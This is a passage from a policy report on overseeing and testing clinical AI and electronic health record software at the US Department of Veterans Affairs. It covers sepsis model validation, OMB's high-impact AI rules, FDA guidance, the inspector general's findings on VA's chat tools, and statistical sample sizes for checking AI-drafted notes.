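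Singh explained the gap in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which vary between hospitals, and dated its onset to when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model was therefore credited with predicting sepsis that doctors already suspected. Singh didn't accuse Epic of getting its analysis wrong, but he thought his team's measure, unlike Epic's, was the one that mattered to patients.

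In 2022 Epic released a second version of its sepsis model, which hospitals train on their own patients' data. By 2026 there was far better evidence on both versions. *Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) pooled the independent studies of the first version. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) followed the second in live use across 227,091 hospital encounters. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) tested the second version at Mass General Brigham in Boston, with the scores hidden from clinicians, before the health system decided whether to use it.

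| Who measured | Version | Where | AUROC | Alerts that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epic | 1 | 3 sites | 0.76–0.83 | – |
| Singh's team | 1 | Michigan | 0.63 | 12% |
| Patel and colleagues | 1 | 11 sites, pooled | 0.65 | – |
| Epic | 2 | 3 sites | 0.83–0.86 | – |
| Wong and colleagues | 2 | 4 health systems | 0.82–0.92 | 13–26% |
| Dutta and colleagues | 2 | 9 hospitals | 0.85–0.94, depending on the definition of sepsis | 11% at one cutoff |

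The second version is clearly better, and this time Epic's figures held up. It beat the first at every site where Wong and colleagues compared them. The improvement is smaller on the ward than the AUROC suggests. At Michigan, with a cutoff that caught 60 percent of cases, 87 percent of alerts were false. The 60 percent also excludes nearly a third of Michigan's sepsis cases, which began in the first hour, before the blood count that the model needs. Counting those cases, the model flagged about 42 percent in advance. In Boston, the AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.75 under one definition when the researchers kept only the scores from before a doctor had ordered a lactate test, which is often an early sign that the doctor suspects sepsis.

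Epic's index of patient deterioration performed about as well as the company had reported (0.79 against 0.80), but its end-of-life model did much worse than reported (0.76 against 0.89). Some of a vendor's figures may be accurate, but a hospital can't tell which without testing the models on its own patients.

### What carries over

A patient whom the sepsis model failed to flag looked the same on the screen as a patient at low risk, just as a lost order in Spokane looked like a delivered one. AI that writes text has the same problem. If a chatbot summarizes a long chart and leaves out an allergy, nothing in the summary shows that it is missing.

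People away from the bedside may also be the only ones who know about a fault. Cerner could list Spokane's stranded orders when the hospital's doctors didn't know the queue existed. In Norway, Riksrevisjonen found that senior management had not heard about known, serious faults before St. Olavs went live. Epic knew how it had defined sepsis for its model, but a nurse receiving an alert had no particular reason to ask. With AI, sometimes the vendor doesn't know about a fault either. Epic had no way to tell how its model performed at Michigan until someone measured it there.

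Staff then have to do the extra checking. At St. Olavs they checked information by hand, and a VA hospital leader told the VA Office of Inspector General about "burnout from a constant state of hypervigilance" over the unknown queue. With the second sepsis model, staff would have to evaluate 21 to 35 alerts to find one case due to develop within 12 hours. In record software, this checking is a workaround that should end when the supplier fixes the fault, but with AI drafts it is permanent because the arrangement depends on a clinician reading and correcting each one.

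Harm can also appear far from its cause. The Norwegian letters failed inside a hospital system, and family doctors elsewhere noticed. St. Olavs also blamed the platform for incidents in light treatment at its skin clinic, which led DSA, Norway's radiation safety authority, to inspect. An error in an AI-drafted note could surface just as far away, because the next reader may be at another hospital months later and, at VA, would have no way of knowing that AI had helped write it.

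### What differs

Faults in record software tend to repeat exactly. Every order sent to an unlinked clinic in Spokane failed, so a single report was enough for Cerner to find the others. Epic and the Norwegian company could likewise search for every letter with the same fault. AI errors are usually unique. A chatbot that drops an allergy from one summary may include it in the next, even for the same patient. No search will find the other summaries with omissions, so someone has to compare the text with the chart. Reconciliation would catch a scribe's note that never arrived but not one that arrived with the wrong dose. The closest parallel at VA is the wrong medication codes.

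AI performance also depends on the patients. In one network of nine hospitals, the AUROC of the first version of a sepsis model ranged from 0.54, barely better than chance, to 0.72. Even after each site had trained the second version on its own data, the cutoff needed to catch 60 percent of cases was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory in Atlanta. If an agency set one cutoff for all its hospitals, the model would catch a different share of cases at each. Record software changes too, as the 62 lost Norwegian referrals show, but the date of an upgrade is known. AI can get worse with no change to the software, because the patients or the way clinicians treat them have changed. Dutta and colleagues found no such drift, although they watched a fixed version for less than six months.

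Riksrevisjonen compared incident reports from before and after go-live at St. Olavs. VA can't do the same for general-purpose chat tools, because they have no go-live date.

Some clinical AI is much easier to turn off than a record system. St. Olavs was still finding new faults 14 months after its switch, but it kept using the platform because a hospital can't work without a patient record. If an AI scribe fails, the doctor can type the note. But hospitals often leave AI running. More than 100 organizations were still using the first sepsis model in August 2025, four years after the Michigan study. Wong and colleagues wanted to test both versions silently but couldn't, because the hospitals already depended on the alerts. Clinicians who have relied on a tool for years may also be out of practice at working without it.

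### Whether AI needs its own oversight

These differences make a serious case for overseeing AI separately. People can agree on whether an order reached the clinic, but whether a patient had sepsis depends on the definition. In Boston, the same model run on the same patients scored from 0.85 to 0.94, depending on which of three standard definitions the researchers used. Whether a summary left out something important is also a matter of judgment. Checking AI therefore takes clinicians and statisticians, who have to repeat the work at each hospital and after each change. An agency that reused its checklist from the record system could confirm that every note was delivered without learning whether the notes were accurate.

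That argument is right about methods but less convincing as a case for separate institutions. VA's worst delays were in warning staff and finding the patients affected, and they had little to do with the type of fault, so a new AI office would face the same problems. Record software needs clinical judgment too, since the wrong codes were exposed only because a clinician doubted a drug warning.

Singh's own remedy was better governance of clinical software tools generally, and more open-source models that hospitals could easily test and turn off if they proved useless. Separation would also create a practical problem at any VA hospital that gets both Oracle's record system and its AI agent. A nurse who finds a diagnosis missing from a chart shouldn't have to work out which product lost it to know whom to tell.

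## Deciding which AI tools need safeguards

Before an agency can test or monitor its AI, it has to list the tools that are used in patient care and decide which ones need safeguards. VA had a list and a federal rule for sorting it, and it classified the ambient scribe as high-impact but not the two chat tools. Other agencies working under the same rule could easily make the same decision.

### Listing tasks as well as products

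VA's annual inventory is a useful start, but it lists only the AI tools that someone has reported, and hospitals can adopt AI without central approval. Few people are available to look for unreported tools. The National AI Institute had three staff, according to VA OIG's *Review of VHA's Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026). That early warning memo led VA to bring its patient safety staff into AI governance.

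A general-purpose chat tool is harder to list than a product built for one job. An entry reading "VA GPT" covers both emailing a colleague and summarizing a cancer patient's chart, so it doesn't show whether the tool needs safeguards. It is better to list the task, such as "drafts a visit note from a transcript in primary care". VA could have started with the 135 prompts in the OIG's sample, which one person could probably read in a day. They were on a Teams site run by the Chief AI Officer's staff.

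User counts are a poor guide to which AI tools need safeguards. Some outlets reported that more than 15,000 staff were using the chat tools, but Bureaucracy Times' *The VA Said Its Chatbots Were Like Search Engines* (2026) notes that this figure appears to combine the active users of two discussion sites. Contracts and update notices are more helpful, because AI can come as part of another product, as Oracle's AI agent does in the Federal EHR.

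### What the federal rule requires

The rule comes from the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets policy for federal agencies. OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), usually cited as M-25-21, took effect on 3 April 2025. It defines AI as high-impact when its output "serves as a principal basis for decisions or actions" with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on any of six things, including human health and safety.

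OMB also lists purposes for which it presumes AI is high-impact. In health care these include patient diagnosis, risk assessment and treatment. An official who decides that a listed use does not meet the definition must notify the agency's chief AI officer in writing, and the agency must publish a summary of the decision and the reasons for it.

The presumption is weaker than it looks because it, too, covers only AI that serves as a principal basis for a decision. An official who believes that clinicians make every decision themselves may never write anything down. But other passages make that belief hard to rely on. OMB states that AI can be high-impact whether or not a person oversees the decision. It also counts the risk when AI "merely informs" a decision, and when the people involved don't know how much the AI influenced it.

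High-impact uses need seven minimum practices:

| Practice | What the agency must do |
|---|---|
| Testing before deployment | Test for expected real-world results; if the code or data are unavailable, query the tool and examine its output |
| Impact assessment | Record the purpose, benefits, data quality, costs and likely effects of using or not using the AI; get an independent review and a signature from whoever accepts the risk |
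| Ongoing monitoring | Test and review the use periodically, looking for changes in the tool, its data or its setting |
| Training | Train and assess the people who operate that particular tool |
| Human oversight | Assign suitable oversight and accountability, with a fail-safe where practicable |
| Remedies | Offer affected people a timely human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate |
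| Feedback | Let users and the public comment, and use what they report |

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document these practices. If a high-impact use does not comply, the agency must safely stop using that AI function.

A chief AI officer can waive a practice for a specific application only after concluding in writing, based on a risk assessment, that following it would increase the overall risk to safety or rights or would unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer can't delegate that decision and must report it to OMB within 30 days and recertify it every year. The agency must publish a summary. Pilots are exempt if they are limited in scale and duration and the chief AI officer has certified them, but the agency should still apply the practices where practicable and let people opt out when possible.

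In a December 2025 memorandum on buying language models, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, OMB advises agencies to check even free open-source models against M-25-21 before using them. The high-impact category was still in use in late August 2026, when the Office of Personnel Management advised that some uses of AI in hiring probably fall outside it, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026).

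M-25-21 doesn't count software as AI if people wrote all the rules it follows. The seven practices presumably wouldn't have applied to the ordering and pharmacy software behind the unknown queue and the wrong drug codes, although those faults did far more documented harm at VA than any AI tool. A hospital's list should also include ordinary software that carries orders, results or medication data.

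### Where FDA regulation ends

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates some clinical software as medical devices, so an agency might hope that FDA has already examined its tools. In 2016, however, Congress took several kinds of software out of the device definition, including certain electronic patient records and some software that supports clinical decisions. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), nonbinding guidance reissued on 29 January, explains how FDA reads the four conditions for decision support. To stay outside device regulation, the software must:

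- not analyze medical images, or signals and patterns from tests and sensors;
- work from medical information, such as symptoms, test results and discharge summaries;
- support or make recommendations to a health professional, without directing them;
- let the professional review the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on it.

Software that measures a tumor on a scan is a device, and so is software that detects sepsis from a patient's record and raises an alarm, because staff have too little time to review its reasoning. Alerts like Epic's seem to fit that description. FDA does not intend to enforce device rules on software that turns a radiologist's written findings into a draft summary with a suggested diagnosis, provided that the findings and guidelines it uses are sound and a clinician finalizes the result. In FDA's transcript of a March town hall, *Clinical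 Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), an FDA official explains that a tool built on a large language model can also fall outside the device rules if it lets the clinician review the basis for its recommendations.

FDA's position on tools that only write notes is less clear. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that FDA has previously treated some documentation software as administrative support, but has not explained how it views the full range of such tools. FDA's conditions also concern the software's intended use, and a VA AI leader told the OIG that the chat tools "are not purpose-built as clinical solutions". An agency can't assume that FDA has checked a general-purpose chatbot its clinicians have started using for notes, so it has to decide for itself what safeguards that use needs.

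### Two tools for the same job

In 2024, under OMB's earlier rules, VA classified the ambient scribe as affecting rights and safety, and in 2025 it classified the scribe as high-impact. The scribe was still a pilot, so VA might have qualified for the pilot exemption, but it applied the safeguards anyway. That was sensible, because a wrong note can mislead the next clinician even in a pilot.

The chat tools did not get the label, although 56 of the 79 clinical prompts in the OIG's sample were for writing notes. A chat tool given the transcript of a visit does the same job as the scribe, except for recording the visit, and a clinician is supposed to correct the draft in both cases.

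VA did not explain the difference by using OMB's category for borderline cases, which covers uses that an agency presumed to be high-impact and then decided were not. VA's 2025 inventory has no entries in that category, according to Nextgov/FCW's *VA's AI chatbots not designated high-impact, despite clinical use, watchdog says*. It lists 152 uses simply as not high-impact.

*VA uses hundreds of AI systems* (Oliverio, 2026) describes a Navy veteran, Markus Williams, whose nurse asked whether AI could help with notes during his appointment. He declined, partly because he didn't know how VA would use it. VA OIG's review doesn't mention clinicians asking patients before pasting their records into a chat tool.

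### The case for leaving the chat tools alone

VA's AI leaders told the inspectors that using a chat tool was like using a search engine, and that users were responsible. They had prioritized rapid access over safeguards they considered impractical. One leader said the guidance was to "push risk management down to the lowest reasonable level".

The search engine comparison is the weakest part of this case. VA OIG replied that a search engine finds links, whereas a chat tool combines and transforms its sources into new text. Someone who doubts a search result can open the page, but a clinician checking a summary of a long chart has to read the chart, which is the work the summary was meant to save.

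The leaders had more support for their point about bureaucracy. The OIG acknowledged that M-25-21 tells agencies to remove unnecessary requirements that hold back innovation, but noted that the memorandum also requires risk management in proportion to the expected risk. In a July 2023 bulletin, VA had warned that generative AI could seriously harm veterans' privacy and safety, and had recommended clear guidance and guardrails. VHA's guidance on using VA GPT in clinical settings was still a draft when the OIG did its review.

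The leader's phrase about the lowest level also differs from OMB's. M-25-21 allows "trained and accountable agency officials at the lowest appropriate level" to accept risk, and encourages agencies to choose officials who answer for the results. That could mean the head of a hospital's primary care service, but the phrase is hard to read as covering each clinician who opens Copilot Chat. A clinician can correct one draft but can't see how often the tool makes mistakes across the hospital, just as one doctor in Spokane couldn't see that thousands of orders were missing.

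A stronger objection is that safeguards are impractical, because staff can ask a general-purpose chatbot for almost anything and VA can't test it for every request. But notes and summaries account for 73 of the 79 clinical prompts in the sample. VA could test the chatbot on those two tasks, give staff the prompts that performed well and tell them to avoid other clinical uses for now. It could presumably reuse some of the work on the scribe, since OMB encourages agencies to streamline approvals for closely related uses with similar risks.

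After the OIG's early warning, a VA official also told Nextgov/FCW that clinicians use AI only for support and that staff always make the decisions. If that kept a tool from being high-impact, the scribe wouldn't be high-impact either, because a clinician reviews its drafts. So VA needs another reason for treating the two differently.

The OIG made a similar argument about its own work. Its team used Copilot Chat to examine interview transcripts and documents for this review, and concluded that the use was not high-impact because its inspectors do not use AI as the principal basis for decisions. That conclusion is reasonable, mainly because the team used standardized prompts that colleagues had reviewed, then checked the output against the source material. VA gave clinicians tips on writing prompts but did not evaluate the prompts or the output.

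### What the OIG recommended and what VA promised

The OIG published its review on 11 June 2026 with three recommendations to the Under Secretary for Health, who runs VHA. VA set April 2027 as the target date for all three.

| OIG's recommendation | VA's answer | What VA plans |
|---|---|---|
| Review current use of the chat tools; define permitted clinical uses, responsibilities and ways to reduce risk | Agreed in principle | Guidance on clinical use, with technical controls, conditions for deployment and penalties for misuse |
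| Evaluate whether the safeguards for tools like the scribe should be adapted for the chat tools | Agreed | Guidance requiring initial and ongoing quality checks when staff use the tools clinically, and an updated list of such tools |
| Build AI risks into patient safety programs and train staff to report them | Agreed | Educational material and changes to the reporting system to track AI incidents |

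VA could have met the OIG's second recommendation by considering the safeguards and then rejecting them. The OIG did not tell VA to reclassify the chat tools, so the recommendation is milder than some descriptions of it. VA's plan goes further than the recommendation required, with testing, impact assessments, monitoring and training, which are four of OMB's seven practices. The plan also promises "transparency mechanisms", which could help with the lack of any mark on AI-written text if VA makes them specific enough.

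However, VA did not commit to calling these uses high-impact. Without that label, M-25-21 does not require VA to stop a use that falls short of the required practices, and VA's chief AI officer need not justify skipping any of them. VA's plan also leaves out human oversight, appeals and public feedback. It does not limit clinical use in the meantime, so clinicians can keep using the chat tools for notes until at least ten months after the OIG's report.

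The clearest public change since June has been in who is responsible. According to Bureaucracy Times, the under secretary who signed VA's response in May resigned effective 6 July. VA's chief technology and AI officer had already announced his departure in March. A workgroup led by the National AI Institute and the Chief AI Office is to write the guidance, so the work may well continue. But VA's published plan doesn't name a person responsible for delivering it, and a new under secretary will inherit a deadline that someone else accepted.

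### A procedure for sorting

An agency can sort its list by asking three questions about each task.

1. **What does the output feed into?** Text that stays in an office file matters less than text that enters a patient's record or prompts a treatment. The agency should look one step past the first reader, because a note may guide a specialist months later.
2. **Who checks it, and against what?** A check counts only if the person has the source, the time to compare it and a reason to look. FDA warns of automation bias, people's tendency to rely too much on automated suggestions, which includes failing to act because nothing prompted them.
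3. **What happens if it is wrong and nobody notices?** The agency should assume that some errors will get through. VA OIG cites a study by Elham Asgari and colleagues of AI-written clinical documentation, which found invented content at a rate of 1.5 percent and omissions at 3.5 percent. The researchers rated 44 percent of the inventions and 17 percent of the omissions as major, meaning that they could have affected diagnosis or treatment if left uncorrected.

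Here is how the questions would sort some typical uses:

| Task | Feeds into | Who can check it | If wrong and unnoticed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis alert | Urgent treatment | Bedside staff, but only for patients it flags | Late treatment | High-impact |
| Scribe's visit note | Patient's record | The clinician who was in the room | Later clinicians act on a false detail | High-impact |
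| Chat tool's note from a transcript | Patient's record | The same clinician | The same | High-impact |
| Chat tool's summary of a long chart | The next treatment decision | Only someone who reads the chart | A missed allergy or diagnosis | High-impact, with the strictest testing |
| Chat tool's minutes of a staff meeting | Office files | Anyone who attended | Inconvenience | Ordinary rules |

The chart summary is arguably riskier than the scribe's note, because the scribe's user heard the conversation and can spot a mistake from memory. VA wrongly classified the scribe as the riskier of the two.

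If nobody can answer one of the questions, the agency should treat the task as high-impact until someone can. If a serious error would probably go unnoticed and the agency can't find a workable way to catch it, the agency should not use AI for that task. M-25-21 already requires agencies to stop using high-impact AI when they can't adequately reduce the risk.

Clinicians who do the task and patient safety staff should answer the questions together, rather than leave the sorting to the team promoting the tool, and an official accountable for any harm should sign the result. The clinicians and safety staff should sort a task again when the tool changes, as Copilot Chat did when it gained web search, and check the shared prompts every few months for unlisted uses. For the chat tools, VA could begin by adding notes and summaries to the 215 uses it already classes as high-impact.

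## Testing before patients are affected

Federal rules require agencies to test high-impact AI before deployment but let them decide how much testing is enough. VA had to make the same judgment about its record system. Before the first hospital went live, VA dealt with every serious fault its testers had listed, but the hospital still lost thousands of orders.

### Closing the known faults

VA's test plan classed a fault as critical if it could make the system fail, and as high-severity if it could do so but staff had an acceptable workaround. The plan called for VA to resolve both kinds before go-live. GAO's *Electronic Health Records* (2021) reported that 17 critical and 361 high-severity faults were still open in late September 2020, a month before Spokane's switch. GAO advised VA to wait until it had closed every critical fault and had either closed each high-severity fault or agreed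 on a workaround with users.

This kind of rule, called a severity gate, stops a site from going live while faults above a set level remain open. GAO briefed congressional staff on 22 October, and Spokane switched two days later with no critical faults open. VA had closed 306 of the high-severity faults. Of the other 55, users had accepted workarounds for 47, seven concerned functions planned for later, and one had a solution that VA had not yet closed out.

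In February 2021 GAO recommended the same condition for every later site, that VA resolve all critical and high-severity faults before going live. VA agreed in principle, but its spokeswoman called GAO's acknowledgment of progress "proof that we can continue to move forward" while fixing problems, according to Army Times' *Watchdog suggests VA halt medical records overhaul until lingering issues are resolved* (2021). Still, GAO found that VA had no critical or high-severity faults open when the four 2022 sites and North Chicago went live. GAO closed both recommendations after seeing the same result at several sites in 2026.

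The gate was worth having, but it did not prevent the failures that harmed patients. Columbus passed it in April 2022, and that year the software failed to put a missed appointment on the schedulers' list. Spokane passed it days before its orders began piling up in the unknown queue. A gate covers only the faults that testers have found and rated as serious. The queue worked as Cerner designed it, so a tester checking the software against its specification might have found nothing to report.

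Workarounds are a second weakness, since staff have to remember each one. GAO (2023) interviewed 63 users at the first three sites, and 51 indicated that they relied on workarounds to do their jobs. That is a small group, and their workarounds may not be the 47 that VA approved. Still, an agency that accepts faults because staff can work around them should limit the number of workarounds in any one job and give each an owner and an end date.

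VA also closed some risks on weak evidence. One was that primary care teams might be unable to change staff availability without filing a help ticket, which would delay appointments. VA closed this risk in September 2020, after Cerner demonstrated that staff could make the change. But the demonstration did little to show what would happen to patients who were already booked when a schedule changed. Inspectors later found that some of those patients' appointments never reached the queue meant to catch them. It would have been more useful to change a schedule and follow every affected patient through to a new appointment.

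### The independent assessment VA dropped

In an operational assessment, people outside the program test whether real users can do their work with a system in its live setting. VA's May 2021 test plan included one, covering efficiency, effectiveness, usability, user satisfaction and training. Program officials later told GAO that they did not intend to do it. They said it would duplicate the evaluations and surveys that followed each go-live and would disrupt the hospitals.

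The first reason has some merit, because VA's own surveys did reveal problems. In 2022, 79 percent of about 2,000 users disagreed that the system enabled quality care, and 89 percent disagreed that it made them as efficient as possible. But users can report only the problems they notice. The Spokane psychiatrist whose follow-up order went to the unknown queue would not have known to report it. An assessor can place test orders and check whether each one arrives where it should.

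Disruption is a fair objection in the weeks after a go-live, when staff are already stretched. That objection was much weaker after April 2023, when VA had stopped adding sites and all five hospitals had been using the system for at least ten months. VA had about three years to run the assessment without delaying anything.

VA accepted GAO's recommendation in May 2023 and said it would reinstate the assessment, but GAO's *Electronic Health Records* (2023) reports that VA set no target date. At a House hearing in December 2025, four months before the Michigan go-lives, GAO's Carol Harris said that going ahead without the assessment posed "unnecessary risk to patient health and safety". The Spokesman-Review's *Leaders of VA health record program tell lawmakers system is on track* (2025) also reports the case for proceeding. Neil Evans, who runs the program, said user satisfaction had risen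 from 7 to 33 percent. Seema Verma of Oracle said the system had been "incident free" for more than 95 percent of each of the past 21 months.

Both figures suggest real improvement, but neither resolves the issue Harris raised. Failures aren't counted as incidents until someone discovers them, and users may be satisfied without knowing that their orders are going missing. VA went live in Michigan as planned. By August 2026 it still had no plans for the assessment, and GAO repeated that VA had not validated that the system met users' needs in practice.

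### What the Pentagon's testers found

The Department of Defense put its version of the same Oracle software through the kind of test that VA dropped. Its rollout began in 2017 at four military facilities in Washington State, starting with Fairchild Air Force Base near Spokane. The Pentagon's test office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, is separate from the programs it judges. Testers watched staff at the first sites use the live system for their ordinary work.

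The office reported in April 2018 that the system was neither operationally effective nor operationally suitable. Users had completed only 56 percent of 197 tasks satisfactorily, and their average usability score was 37 out of 100. The office blamed poor usability, too little training and inadequate help desk support. It advised the Pentagon to delay further sites until testing was complete and the program had corrected the deficiencies. The next group of hospitals went live in September 2019. Later testing found the system effective for basic work in conventional clinics but not in some specialties. It still found problems with training and usability, but the rollout continued to completion.

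Harris has called this kind of testing "one of the reasons DoD was able to successfully deploy" the system, according to U.S. Medicine's *VA Moving Ahead with Plans to Restart EHR Rollout Next Year*. That is plausible, though nobody can separate the test's effect from other differences between the two departments, such as the military's younger and generally healthier patients. The test came too late for patients at the first four sites, but it gave the Pentagon a blunt assessment, from people with no stake in the schedule, before the system reached most military hospitals.

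VA had that finding 30 months before its own first go-live, a few miles away in Spokane. The finding concerned a different configuration, so VA could reasonably have expected to do better, but the difference was also a reason to test its own configuration after Spokane and before Walla Walla. An independent operational assessment needs live users, so it belongs between the first site and the second, and protecting patients at the first site requires other methods.

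### How often AI notes are wrong

Asgari and colleagues published the best-known error rates for AI-written notes in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025, but people often quote them without saying what they are percentages of. The researchers had a language model write clinical notes from consultation transcripts in 18 experiments that varied the prompt and the workflow. Clinicians then compared 450 notes with the transcripts, sentence by sentence.

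| | Invented content | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
| What the clinicians checked | 12,999 sentences in the notes | 49,590 sentences in the transcripts |
| Sentences with an error | 191 (1.5%) | 1,712 (3.5%) |
| Of those, major | 84 (44%) | 286 (17%) |
| Major errors per 100 notes | 19 | 64 |

The 1.5 percent invention rate is a share of sentences, not notes, and these notes averaged 29 sentences each. Dividing the study's major inventions by its notes gives almost one for every five notes, as the last row shows. Since one note can contain several errors, the share of notes affected is probably smaller.

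These rates should not be read as those of any product now on sale, because they cover drafts that no clinician had corrected and include early set-ups that the researchers later improved. Models have also become much better since. An agency can still learn from the study to ask any vendor quoting an error rate whether it is per sentence or per note, and to test the prompt along with the tool, because changing the prompt changed the error rate. VA OIG cites the study for the second point.

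A test also needs a baseline, which VA lacked for its lost orders. Doctors leave things out of the notes they type themselves, so a scribe that makes some errors may still be an improvement. Reviewers should score a sample of clinicians' own notes in the same way, against a recording of the visit. Approval ratings, such as those from the early months of VA's scribe pilot, can't replace this comparison, because a clinician who has missed an error will be just as pleased with the note.

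### How many clean notes are enough

If reviewers check 300 AI-drafted notes and find no serious error, the tool may still make serious errors. If one note in every 100 had a serious error, the chance of drawing 300 clean notes in a row would be 0.99 to the 300th power, or about 5 percent. Statisticians therefore put a 95 percent upper bound of 1 percent on the error rate after 300 clean notes.

The same reasoning works for a sample of any size. If the true rate is *p*, the chance that *n* notes are all clean is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives roughly 3/*n*, so the rule is to divide three by the number of clean notes.

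Whether a bound is good enough depends on how many notes the tool will write. The example below assumes 50,000 notes a month, which VA's roughly 4,000 scribe users would reach with about a dozen each.

| Clean notes in the test | Highest rate still plausible | Serious errors a month that rate would allow |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 5,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 500 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 50 |

The true number could be far lower, or zero. The table gives the worst case that the test did not rule out, and the person who approves the tool accepts that risk.

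Reviewing 300 notes is more than enough to find a bad tool, but justifying confidence in a good one takes a larger sample. If one note in ten had a serious error, reviewers would have a 96 percent chance of finding at least one such note in the first 30. An agency can therefore save a lot of effort by starting with a small sample and continuing only if those notes are clean.

The rule has conditions, and real tests often break them:

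- **The sample must resemble the work.** Notes from keen volunteers in primary care say little about a psychiatry clinic. If 3,000 notes come equally from ten hospitals, each hospital has contributed only 300, so the bound for any one of them is still 1 percent. Epic's sepsis model showed how much the hospital can matter.
- **Reviewers must catch the errors.** If they notice only 80 percent of serious ones, 300 clean notes are consistent with a rate of 1.25 percent. The agency can measure this by planting known errors in some of the notes.
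- **The notes must be new.** A team that fixes the prompt after finding an error and then retests on the same notes has shown only that it fixed those notes.

If reviewers find one serious error in *n* notes, the upper bound on the error rate rises to about 4.7/*n*, and if they find two, it rises to 6.3/*n*. With two serious errors in 3,000 notes, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 0.21 percent, or 105 errors a month.

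If each note takes ten minutes, which is a guess, checking 3,000 notes would take 500 hours of clinicians' time. But staff in Spokane spent about twice that long dealing with lost orders, after the harm had occurred.

### Testing an AI tool step by step

An agency can gather that evidence in steps, without exposing many patients to an untested tool. Testing starts with past cases and progresses to live ones, and a tool moves to the next step only after passing the current one.

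**1. Test on local data.** The first test uses past cases from the agency's own hospitals. VA OIG quotes the SAFER Guides, safety guidance from the federal health IT office, which call for "real-world testing and monitoring with local data". Before seeing any output, clinicians testing a chart summary tool would choose the cases and write down what each summary must mention. Otherwise they will tend to judge a summary by how well it reads. The cases should include difficult ones, such as VA patients with records in both VistA and the Federal EHR, and patients who depend on one easily missed drug, like the veteran who needed daily prednisone.

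Thirty cases are enough to reject a poor tool, and about 300 are enough to justify the next step. The deliberately difficult cases should be counted separately because they will make the error rate higher than it would be in ordinary use.

**2. Silent trial.** In a silent trial, the tool works on live cases while clinicians treat patients as usual, without seeing its output. Reviewers later compare that output with the clinicians' decisions. This catches problems that tests on past cases miss. For instance, a live chart may lack that morning's lab results, which a stored chart would include. It is also the only step that shows what the tool would have added to care without letting it influence that care. Mass General Brigham tested the sepsis model this way.

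In a test of a scribe, the clinician would write the note as usual, and only the reviewers would see the tool's draft. This step should be short because patients have to agree to the recording and the clinician saves no time. It should also come before clinicians depend on the tool as they did on the sepsis alerts. Clinicians may already depend on VA's chat tools, but VA could still run the most popular shared prompts on past charts and compare the results.

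**3. The agency pilots the scribe with a small, supervised group.** Clinicians now see the drafts and correct them. The agency keeps each draft, the signed note and, for a while, the recording. Reviewers count the serious errors in the drafts and how many remain in the signed notes. Comparing the two counts gives the only direct evidence of how much protection human review provides, and both the case for the scribe and VA's defense of the chat tools depend on that protection. If clinicians caught nine in ten errors, an error rate of 1 percent in the drafts would fall to 0.1 percent in the signed notes, but nine in ten is only an assumption until someone measures it.

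Twenty clinicians seeing ten patients a day would produce 3,000 notes in 15 working days. The pilot should include some clinicians who are unenthusiastic about AI and some who are busy, because both will use the tool differently from volunteers. It should last longer than 15 days, because people tend to check drafts less carefully once they trust them.

Reviewers from outside the team promoting the tool should do the counting. For AI, the independent operational assessment belongs at this step, and it costs far less than it would for a hospital record system. Reviewers should also follow some notes to their next reader, such as a specialist or pharmacist, and check that the right text arrived.

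The agency should write its decision criteria before the first test, because people find it easy to explain away a disappointing result once they have seen it.

### Making the decision to proceed

VA collected plenty of evidence about its record system but had few rules for acting on it. By January 2023 the program had run 55 questionnaires on staff readiness at 28 sites. Few people responded, and the results indicated that users were not ready. VA had no target for user satisfaction, and in October 2022 officials told GAO that they wanted to make technical improvements before setting one. GAO concluded that VA therefore had no basis for deciding when satisfaction had improved enough to add hospitals.

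VA later set satisfaction targets based on industry benchmarks. As of December 2025, four months before the Michigan go-live, its scores were improving but still below those targets. GAO had asked only that VA show improvement toward them before going live again, so VA could proceed without meeting them. A target that a program can miss without consequence helps track progress but is not a go or no-go criterion.

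The schedule also made it harder to say no. At the December hearing, the subcommittee's chairman, Tom Barrett, said "the timeline is locked in". Hospitals need a date so they can book trainers and reduce appointments around the switch. But there should also be an earlier decision day, when a named official can still postpone the switch at a cost the agency has already budgeted for.

Written criteria for a scribe might look like this. The numbers are examples, and an agency should set its own based on how many notes it expects and what errors its clinicians make without AI.

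| Step | Go if | Stop if |
|---|---|---|
| Local data | No serious error in 300 ordinary cases, and reviewers caught at least 90% of planted errors | The tool repeatedly drops allergies, current drugs or suicide risk |
| Silent trial | Results match the first step at each hospital, and no drafts go missing | One hospital or patient group does clearly worse |
| Supervised pilot | Upper bound of 0.1% on serious errors in signed notes, and no more of them than in clinicians' own notes | Any patient harmed by an error the clinician could not have spotted |
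| Final decision | No critical fault open; every workaround has an owner and an end date | Anyone needed to run the tool safely is not yet trained or in post |

Clinical AI needs a different definition of severity from the one VA used for its record system. VA rated a fault partly by whether staff had a way around it. For almost any fault in AI text, the workaround is for the clinician to notice and correct it. If an agency assumes clinicians will do so without measuring how often they do, it will rate almost no fault in an AI tool as critical. A fault should instead be rated critical if it could seriously harm a patient and the person using the tool would probably miss it. By that definition, the unknown queue would have been critical on the first day.

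The accountable official should have the reviewers' full report, including any objections, before signing. The SAFER Guides suggest putting data scientists on the committees that oversee AI. That would help here, because someone has to know that finding no errors in 300 notes does not mean the tool makes none. The written approval should also specify the version of the tool, the prompts, the tasks and the hospitals it covers. A new hospital wouldn't have to repeat all the testing, but it should check 300 of its own notes before its clinicians rely on the tool.

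## Monitoring for failures that nobody reports

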